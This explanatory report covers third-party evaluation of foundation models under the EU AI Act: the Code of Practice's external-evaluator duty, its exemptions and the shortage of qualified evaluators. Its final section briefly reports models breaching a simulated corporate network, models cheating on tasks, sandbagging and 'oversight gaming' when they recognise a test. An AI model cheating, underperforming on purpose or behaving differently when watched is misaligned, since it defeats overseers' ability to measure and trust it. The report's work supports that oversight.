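# Third-party audits of foundation models under the EU AI Act: the expertise gap between auditors and AI labs

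## What the AI Act requires of foundation models and where third parties come in

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, with stricter rules for riskier uses. One chapter covers the large models on which many of these products are built. Engineers call them foundation models; the Act's term is general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model. The chapter binds any company that places such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers.

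The few companies at the frontier (the "labs") test their own models for dangerous abilities. They also sell those models, which is the usual reason for wanting an outside check. But such a check is of little use if the outsider lacks the skill, access or time to find what the lab missed, and few organisations have all three. How much that matters in Europe depends on where the law gives outsiders a role, and for foundation models that role is smaller than one might expect.

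### Which models and which companies

According to the European Commission's published answers on the Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds parts such as a user interface. A chatbot is a system, and the neural network that produces its replies is the model. Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products.

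That definition sets no numerical threshold, so the Commission's guidelines add a rough one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six of these operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^23.

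The heavier duties start at a compute threshold a hundred times higher. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a GPAI model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it has them once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. A model of 100 billion parameters trained on the same 17 trillion tokens would pass that threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The usual example is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

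The threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it must meet the extra duties until the Commission agrees. Citing good safeguards will generally not succeed, because in the Commission's view they make a systemic risk acceptable but do not show that the model never posed one.

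The duties fall on the model's provider. Article 3 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. An employer that buys chatbot licences for its staff is not a provider. A company that retrains somebody else's model becomes one only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute.

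The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. According to the European Commission, internal use can count as placing a model on the market, at least when that use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A model that a lab keeps only for its own experiments is probably exempt. If so, these rules give outsiders no right to examine it, however capable it is.

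The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises GPAI models. In law, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission.

### Duties, dates and fines

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider of a GPAI model to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must cover how the provider tested the model and what the tests found, and the AI Office can demand to see it. A record of the lab's own testing should therefore exist even if no outsider takes part.

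Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and they must document it.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
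- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion, theft and leaks.

Article 55 does not specify which tools count as state of the art, how hard the tester must try or who the tester should be. Much of that detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 drafted by independent experts. Its safety and security chapter, one of three, covers only models with systemic risk.

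A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the Code. Complying with a European harmonised standard offers more legal protection, because it creates a presumption that the provider has met the duties the standard covers. Codes of practice create no such presumption, as the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirm. That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

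The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a release with a new name in late 2026 may still fall under the 2027 deadline. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it does, because the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training.

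Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider commitments the provider made under the Code. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal.

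The Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool and formal powers as the fallback, but it soon used the formal powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received information requests. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, one set of requests dealt with safety and security, including independent external evaluations of models. The Commission has not named the recipients. Its questions about external evaluations suggest that it regards them as part of what it supervises, although Article 55 does not mention them.

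### Evaluation, audit and conformity assessment

People use these words loosely in the debate about the Act, but a lab passing one of the three checks does not mean it has passed the others.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, in an uplift study, the evaluator gives the same task to two groups of people, one with the model's help and one without, and measures how much better the group with the model does. The result describes the model under the conditions of the test.

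An audit is an independent check of a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. If a lab has publicly promised to run certain tests before every release, for example, an auditor might check whether it ran them on the version it released and acted on the results. The auditor may commission an evaluation but may also work largely from records and interviews. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires audits of this general kind for very large online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent requirement for GPAI models.

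Conformity assessment, a term from product law, is the AI Act's name for the process of showing whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. For example, a company must complete a conformity assessment before it puts a system that identifies people remotely by their faces on the market. For many high-risk systems, the company may do the assessment itself. The definition covers only systems, so strictly speaking nobody can perform a conformity assessment of a foundation model under the Act.

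### Where outsiders can check

The Code commits its signatories, with exceptions, to hire outside evaluators themselves, but the Act does not require providers to do so. The Act comes closest in a recital. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should conduct and document adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". On this wording, a provider may do all of its testing in-house. The Decoder likewise noted that the first draft of the Code called for independent expert testing before deployment, while the Act itself did not yet provide for such external audits.

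The text of the Act allows a lab that has not signed the Code to do without outside evaluators altogether. But the lab would have to persuade the Commission that its own arrangements are adequate, and the Commission may well judge them against the Code. Hiring outside evaluators is therefore something between a free choice and a legal duty. It is based on the Code, which is voluntary, but most of the relevant companies have signed the Code and the Commission consults it when judging them.

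The AI Office also had not settled who qualifies as an evaluator when the duties began. Ten months later, in June 2026, the European Commission invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications that evaluators engaged by providers should have (*Call for participants*, 2026).

The Commission can also have experts of its own choosing evaluate a model. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a GPAI model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The AI Office may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed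 rules on access and on the choice of experts. These experts work for the regulator, not the lab, and the AI Office expressly excluded them from its workshop on evaluators hired by providers. Because the power is discretionary, a provider can bring a model to market and keep it there without the Commission's experts ever examining it.

Notified bodies are the most formal of the outside checkers but the least relevant to foundation models. They are organisations that EU member states have designated to assess products before sale, and the Act gives them a role in the conformity assessment of some high-risk AI systems. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. The other high-risk systems that involve them are in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical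 devices.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council made the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment required for a high-risk system that a lab builds on its own GPAI model. The Office must entrust the assessment to a notified body. This should mostly affect biometric systems, because the new rule excludes AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. The high-risk requirements apply only from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

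Even then, the notified body examines the system. If a lab sells a tool that infers emotions from faces and runs on the same model as its chatbot, a notified body may have to assess the tool. Its certificate would cover the tool's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems, but not whether the underlying model can help an attacker break into a power company's network. That question falls under Article 55, where the outsiders are evaluators the lab hires or experts the Commission chooses to appoint.

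### The parts of the expertise gap

Even when an outsider takes part, the check can fail for different reasons. A team without the necessary skill may not find out what a model can do, and so report that it is safe when it is not. There are too few competent teams, so one may be busy with another lab's release. The lab may give evaluators access only to the model's answers when the question concerns its internal workings, or give them a week for a month's work. An evaluator who needs the lab's next contract may soften the report.

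Improving one of skill, numbers, access, time or independence does not automatically improve the others. Training more evaluators does not change what a lab lets them see. The Commission can demand access, backed by a large fine, but it still needs people who know how to evaluate the model. Some remedies even conflict. The quickest way for an evaluator or a regulator to gain skill is to recruit from the labs, which puts its independence in question.

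## When a lab must hire outside evaluators and when it is excused

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to their own testing, unless an exemption applies. A model is exempt if it closely resembles an earlier one. The drafters also allowed for a shortage of evaluators by exempting labs that search for a qualified evaluator but fail to appoint one.

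### What triggers the duty

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a non-profit's online copy of the text, the duty to hire outside evaluators is part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before it places a model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. It must repeat these steps when it has reason to believe that its earlier conclusion no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. It need not redo work that is still appropriate, so an update does not always require a new outside evaluation. The quick automated tests that labs run during training do not have to involve outsiders.

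Appendix 3.5 applies to each risk separately, so a team of virologists cannot fulfil the duty for cyberattacks. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also examine any other systemic risks it identifies.

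A late 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute suggests that labs' early use of outside evaluators was uneven. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it listed outside testers for biology, cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour, among other areas. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it listed two outside testers, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research, both of which tested for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended). These tests mainly concern loss of control. Anthropic would have needed further evaluators or an exemption for the other three risks, though it may have had outside tests that the comparison missed.

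### Who is qualified and independent

An outside evaluator is "adequately qualified" if it has significant expertise in the risk concerned and skill and experience in evaluating models, has appropriate information security, and has agreed to protect any confidential commercial information it needs. The Code lists indicators of expertise for evaluation teams in general, such as a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field, but Appendix 3.5 lists none for outside evaluators.

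Two of the three conditions for qualifying as an evaluator concern secrecy. A university group without proper security is unqualified even if its biologists are excellent, and so is an evaluator that refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement the work requires. The lab itself decides whether an evaluator meets the conditions and explains its choice to the AI Office.

The Code's glossary defines "independent external" as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control when it reaches its conclusions, with contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. An individual academic can therefore qualify. An ordinary fee presumably does not create financial dependence, since otherwise a lab could hardly hire anyone. It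 is less clear whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one lab qualifies, because the glossary gives no percentage at which that income becomes dependence.

### The exemption for similar models

A signatory may skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, a smaller, cheaper version of a lab's flagship from last year would have to meet three conditions to qualify. First, the lab must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the old one on simple benchmarks of general ability and abilities relevant to the risk, although the lab may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. A new flagship that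 outperforms everything the lab has released will normally fail the benchmark condition, so the exemption should not cover the most important models.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. Neither condition requires an outside evaluation. A model from early 2025 that only its developer tested can therefore serve as the reference, and so can a later one for which the lab found no evaluator. If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are not acceptable, the lab has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

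### The exemption after a failed search

To use the other exemption, a lab must search for evaluators early and promptly notify those it identifies. The Code does not define "early". Its example of a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Because this is only an example, a lab could instead write to every evaluator it knows.

The exemption can apply when a lab has failed to appoint a qualified evaluator, even if one exists. Suitable evaluators may have no free staff or may reject the lab's terms. The text does not cover the case where a willing evaluator charges more than the lab wants to pay, though the AI Office might well doubt that such a lab had really tried to appoint one.

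A lab that searches for outside evaluators and fails to find them must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can do so through its safety margin, the gap it keeps between the danger it measured and the level it considers unacceptable. The Code requires a margin for every risk and lists weak testing among the reasons for it, but does not specify how large it must be.

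Suppose a lab plans to release a new flagship model in 13 weeks and has no outside evaluator for biological weapons risks. If it opens a public call immediately, the call takes four weeks and the evaluation takes at least four more by the Code's rule of thumb. That leaves at most five weeks to choose an evaluator, agree a contract and act on the results, which is tight but possible. If the lab waited five weeks to open the call, it would have no time left for those steps, even if the call found an evaluator.

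Two groups respond. One is made up of experienced virologists who have never evaluated a model, so it is not adequately qualified. The other has done this work before but is busy with a competitor's model until after the release date. If three months counts as early, the lab is now excused from hiring outside evaluators for biology. It still needs them for cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, and its own staff must still test the model's biological abilities to the Code's standard.

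Suppose also that the lab's rules require extra safeguards once a model scores 60% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, and that its own team measures 52%. With an outside evaluation to support this result, the lab might have added a margin of 5 points and got 57%, which is below the limit. Without one, it doubles the margin to 10 points and gets 62%. It must then add safeguards such as stricter filters, and it may also limit the release to vetted users or postpone it until the busy evaluator is free. But if the lab raises the margin to only 7 points, it gets 59% and can release the model as planned. Both margins take the uncertainty into account, and the Code contains no figure that the AI Office could use to reject the smaller one.

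The lab does not need the AI Office's approval to use the exemption. It must justify not having an outside evaluator in its Model Report, the document on a model's risks that signatories send to the AI Office by the time of release. If the AI Office considers the lab to be acting in good faith, the lab may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one. In the interim report, the lab must explain why the risks are acceptable and say whether outside evaluators informed the decision to release, but it need not explain why it had none. The AI Office may therefore not read about the lab's search for evaluators until three weeks after the model's release.

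The lab in this example has kept all its commitments, although no outsider has checked whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The scarcer evaluators are, the more often a lab's honest search for one will fail, especially in fields with few specialists and when several labs release models at once. The chapter's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. Each provider must assess four risks, so every round of flagship models could require 20 to 60 outside evaluations, although one organisation may cover several risks.

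Without this exemption, a shortage of qualified evaluators would force a lab to hold back its model for a reason outside its control or hire someone unqualified. A reassuring report from an unqualified evaluator may well be worse than no report, because it would leave the lab with no reason to widen its safety margin.

### Outside evaluators after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code separately requires signatories, after release, to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This duty also does not apply to similarly safe models, but a lab that fails to find evaluators is not exempt. The lab publishes criteria and outsiders apply. It may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain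 ground rules. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

In the example, the busy biology evaluator could apply for this access once it has time. But nobody is obliged to apply, and by then people are already using the model. A late warning is least useful if the lab has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because the lab cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

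### How the rule took shape

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, was vague about who should do the independent testing. According to The Decoder, it named the AI Office as a possible tester alongside third parties and did not specify who had the expertise to test the most complex models.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. At least 91% considered each of the measures technically feasible, but that does not mean there were enough people to carry them out.

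The commitments in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) required independent external assessments before release unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe". The draft's detailed measures applied this requirement to every systemic risk the provider had identified, starting on 2 November 2025.

The final text of July 2025 dropped the delayed start but loosened the requirement in two ways. The third draft called for outside assessments of systemic risk that included model evaluations, whereas Appendix 3.5 of the final text requires only the evaluations. Outsiders therefore need not judge the rest of the lab's risk assessment, which makes the duty less like an audit. In the third draft, any added capability over earlier models also ruled out the exemption, but the final text lets labs disregard minor increases.

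### The arguments over a default duty

Microsoft opposed the duty in two papers that do not carry its name. Its German subsidiary sent both to the economics ministry, according to the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2026).

The February 2025 paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, dealt mostly with confidentiality and the burden on labs. The second draft expected labs to give evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. Microsoft replied that labs normally admit only selected assessors, under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the Code to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as external research and rewards for people who report flaws.

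In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, published in April 2025, Microsoft asked for outside assessment to be optional. It cited Recital 114 of the Act, which mentions internal and external testing as alternatives. It also argued that a duty to hire outside assessors would use up limited safety resources without clear benefit, because there were few expert assessors and the criteria for judging the validity of their tests were still in development. Microsoft wanted the Code only to encourage outside assessment, and only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the lab lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and the lab could find qualified assessors.

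Other industry groups objected to the Code's burden more generally. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve associations considered the third draft's reporting obligations too cumbersome. By contrast, Küsters warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that US technology companies were turning the Code into a document that merely legitimised what they already did, and found the role of external evaluations unclear. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for compulsory testing by qualified and independent third parties, according to the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025).

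*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), published by the think tank interface, makes the most direct case for requiring labs to hire outside evaluators by default. Soder and Oueslati argue that a lab that relies on internal testing writes and grades its own exam, and that commercial pressure can bias the result because testers have so much freedom in choosing their methods. They also point out that a small company building on a foundation model usually cannot make the developer prove that the model is safe, and that the EU already requires outside checks for products such as syringes and boilers.

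The comparison with boilers is limited because evaluators have no settled tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models, as inspectors do for boilers. The yearly audits of large platforms under the Digital Services Act are a better precedent because the market for such assessments was also young, as Soder and Oueslati noted.

Microsoft concluded that requiring labs to hire outside evaluators would be premature because few were qualified. Soder and Oueslati agreed that qualified evaluators were scarce, but thought a requirement would give new ones the certainty they needed to enter the market. They proposed excusing a lab only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. Their argument is plausible for the long run, but a requirement creates demand at once, while training specialists takes years.

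The final rule is close to what interface proposed. Labs must hire outside evaluators by default, and the example the rule gives of a search for them lasts about four weeks. The rule also reflects two of Microsoft's three conditions, since a lab is exempt if its model adds no material risk or if the lab cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The drafters did not adopt the third, which would have excused any lab with enough expertise of its own. This would have defeated the purpose of the rule, because the labs with the most dangerous models generally have the most expertise.

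A month after the final text came out, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, published its view. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Assessors might confirm a lab's results, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the lab lacks. The Forum also found that few organisations could do this rigorously and securely, and that their results were hard to compare without technical standards.

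The Code is consistent with much of this, since it requires outside evaluations in addition to internal ones. It differs from the Frontier Model Forum on who decides when a lab needs outside evaluators, which the Forum leaves to the developer. Some of the work the Forum describes, such as a review of the lab's methods on paper, would also not satisfy Appendix 3.5, which requires outsiders to evaluate the model themselves.

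### Companies that have not signed

Twenty-six companies initially signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and, despite its objections, Microsoft. A company that has not signed the safety and security chapter does not have to look for an evaluator or explain why it has none, but it must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The Commission has indicated that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. They also cannot cite commitments under the Code to reduce a fine. Their position may change, because the Commission can give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Decoder took this to mean that outside testing would become compulsory for everyone, though the Act does not specify the consequences.

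Under the Act, outside evaluation is recommended but not required. A company that has signed the chapter, however, has committed itself to outside evaluation unless an exemption applies. If it ignores that commitment, it does not automatically break the Act, but it can no longer rely on the Code to show that it has assessed the risk properly.

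## What skills an evaluation demands and how a lack of them distorts the result

A lab that signs the Code must ensure that its model evaluations have "high scientific and technical rigour", and this presumably covers the evaluations it hires outsiders to do. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines rigour through three properties:

- Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. A test lacks it if the model saw the answers during training, for example.
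- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. A model that breaks into an undefended network may fail against one with a security team.
- Reproducibility means that other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A team can achieve one without the others. If its software contains a bug, for example, everyone who reruns it will get the same wrong result.

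A test from late 2026 shows how much work this standard involves. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an attack on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. No lab hired AISI under the Code, but an evaluator hired to assess the risk of cyberattacks would have to take much the same steps.

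### The threat model

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI model to do harm, what steps they would take, and which of those steps the AI model would make easier. Writing one takes knowledge of the relevant field, such as how criminals get into company networks or at what point an amateur trying to grow a virus usually fails. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before 2025, adds that detailed threat models often require highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods.

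Machine learning engineers without this knowledge tend to test whatever is easy to test. They may ask the model textbook questions about virology when the obstacle is practical laboratory work. They may also phrase the questions as an expert would, although the threat model concerns a novice. AISI suggested taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. It also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so little ability in one area does not show that the model is harmless in the others.

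France's national institute for AI evaluation recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision they are informing and which results would change it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For example, a lab deciding whether to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability needs a test that is accurate around that level. A test on which every recent model scores close to 0% or 100% will not help the lab decide.

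### Choosing or building the tasks

The cheapest option is to use an existing public test. AISI began this way in cybersecurity, with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player has to find text hidden in a computer system. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticises these puzzles as too simple and unrealistic, and says they poorly represent defenders who watch for intruders. AISI therefore started to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

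Zero Energy took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists its protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and a separate workstation for administrators. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without login details, and must obtain an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research division.

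AISI deliberately planted a route to the goal in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. This makes Zero Energy more realistic, but it also makes failure harder to interpret. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, the model might have been too weak, or the network might have had no way in. It was unclear which until the two newer models succeeded, showing that there was a way in.

A team that cannot build its own tasks risks using a test that no longer measures capability. OpenAI faced this problem with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI worried models might have seen the material in training, so it made a new version from recent flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the old version and 39% on the new one, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may simply be harder, so the drop does not prove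 that the model had memorised anything. But a team that used only the old version could not have distinguished Astra from a much stronger model.

The team also needs a way to score the answers. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but reveal less than open ones. For open questions, AISI had domain experts write marking guides, used another AI model to apply them, and checked its marks against those of human experts. Without that last check, a team may rely on a model that gives high marks to plausible answers that would fail in a laboratory.

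### Elicitation

A model rarely shows its full ability when someone simply types in the task. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing that ability out. According to AISI, the methods include rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks and getting round its safeguards. Evaluators also use scaffolding, which is software around the model that can, for example, give it tools or feed its output back to it.

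The Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. It must minimise the risk that evaluators fail to bring out an ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and give the model tools equivalent to those it will have in products.

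Matching the attackers is a demanding standard. The Code does not specify how skilled they are, but its rules on protecting models from theft suggest the scale. They describe a hostile group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If such a group spent three months getting the most out of a model, it would do 30 person-months of work, compared with about three for a team of three evaluators with four weeks.

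The run times on Zero Energy show how much a time limit alone can change an evaluation's result. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a fastest time of 5 hours and 18 minutes and a median of 15.4 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the model would have scored 0 out of 12. With a 15-hour limit, it would have failed at least half the time, assuming it worked the same way under a deadline. The older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours, so even a 40-hour limit would have turned more than half of its successes into failures.

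The evaluators had to know that the model could make use of days of working time, and they had to build software that kept it working that long. Money was not the main obstacle, since the median successful run cost $168 for the newer model and $429 for the older one.

A larger budget does not always help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gave six models up to $10,000 per run to try to speed up the training of a small language model. It then estimated how much each model could spend before human work became a cheaper way to get the same improvement. Its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved none. A competent team therefore records how performance changes as spending rises. If performance is still rising when the budget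 runs out, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If a team tries 50 prompts on the same 20 tasks and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. AISI avoided this by using one set of tasks to develop its methods and another to measure the result. This is standard practice in machine learning, but a virologist who is new to evaluation might not know it.

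### Running the model

Running the test is mostly software engineering, and small errors, such as a tool crash or a safety filter left on, can change the result. One of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. AISI excluded it and reported 11 successes in 11 completed runs. A less careful team might have counted that run as a failure of the model.

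Even the strongest teams make serious mistakes at this stage. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, said the models started "from a position of assumed compromise". They still had no login details, but they had skipped a stage that an outside attacker would normally face.

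The error occurred even though AISI had spent five months on the range, with help from a specialist company and the national cybersecurity agency. It made the models look more capable than the test had shown. The result is good evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold in a network like this one, but weaker evidence that they could get that foothold themselves. Readers can correct for this because AISI published the error, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. A less skilled team might have missed the error and reported that the models could break in from outside.

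Labs make such errors too. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

These cases are a good reason to take reproducibility seriously, because nobody else can find an evaluator's mistakes if it keeps no records of how it ran and scored its tests. In 2026 an international network of government institutes, whose members include the EU and the UK, completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators. According to AISI, the guidance covers the settings under which a model produces its answers, the scoring criteria, the logs a team should keep and common debugging problems.

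### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the record of everything a model wrote and did during a run. Two runs with the same score can have different transcripts. In one, the model may have had no idea how to proceed, while in the other it was one step from success when a tool stopped working. A team that looks only at the final scores will treat the two failures alike.

Models also cheat, for instance by finding the stored answer instead of solving the task. Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. The review detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so even a very skilled team depended on what the lab told it.

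Reviewing evaluation runs requires some automation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Even if much of that was the same text processed repeatedly, few teams could read 12 such runs in full. Somebody still has to know what the automated reviewer should look for and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might hide an ability, or follow rules that it would break if it thought nobody was checking. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how people grade, reward or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI measures metagaming only where it appears in the model's written reasoning, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without writing this down. Evaluators can make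 tests more realistic and compare the model's behaviour across settings, and with enough access they can examine its internal workings. An inexperienced team is more likely to accept good behaviour in a test as genuine.

### The statistics of failure

Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. Ten failures are weak evidence of inability, though the evaluator may be tempted to report that the model cannot do the task.

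If the model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. With 100 failures in 100 attempts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. For larger samples in which every attempt fails, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

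Even a low success rate can matter, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success and reporting that the model failed. A criminal who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs, those 50 attempts would cost $8,400.

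The calculation also works for successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which puts its true success rate above about 78% at the same confidence level. But this applies only to that network and that setup. A thousand more runs would only narrow the estimate, so the team needs more tasks to learn how the model would do on a different network.

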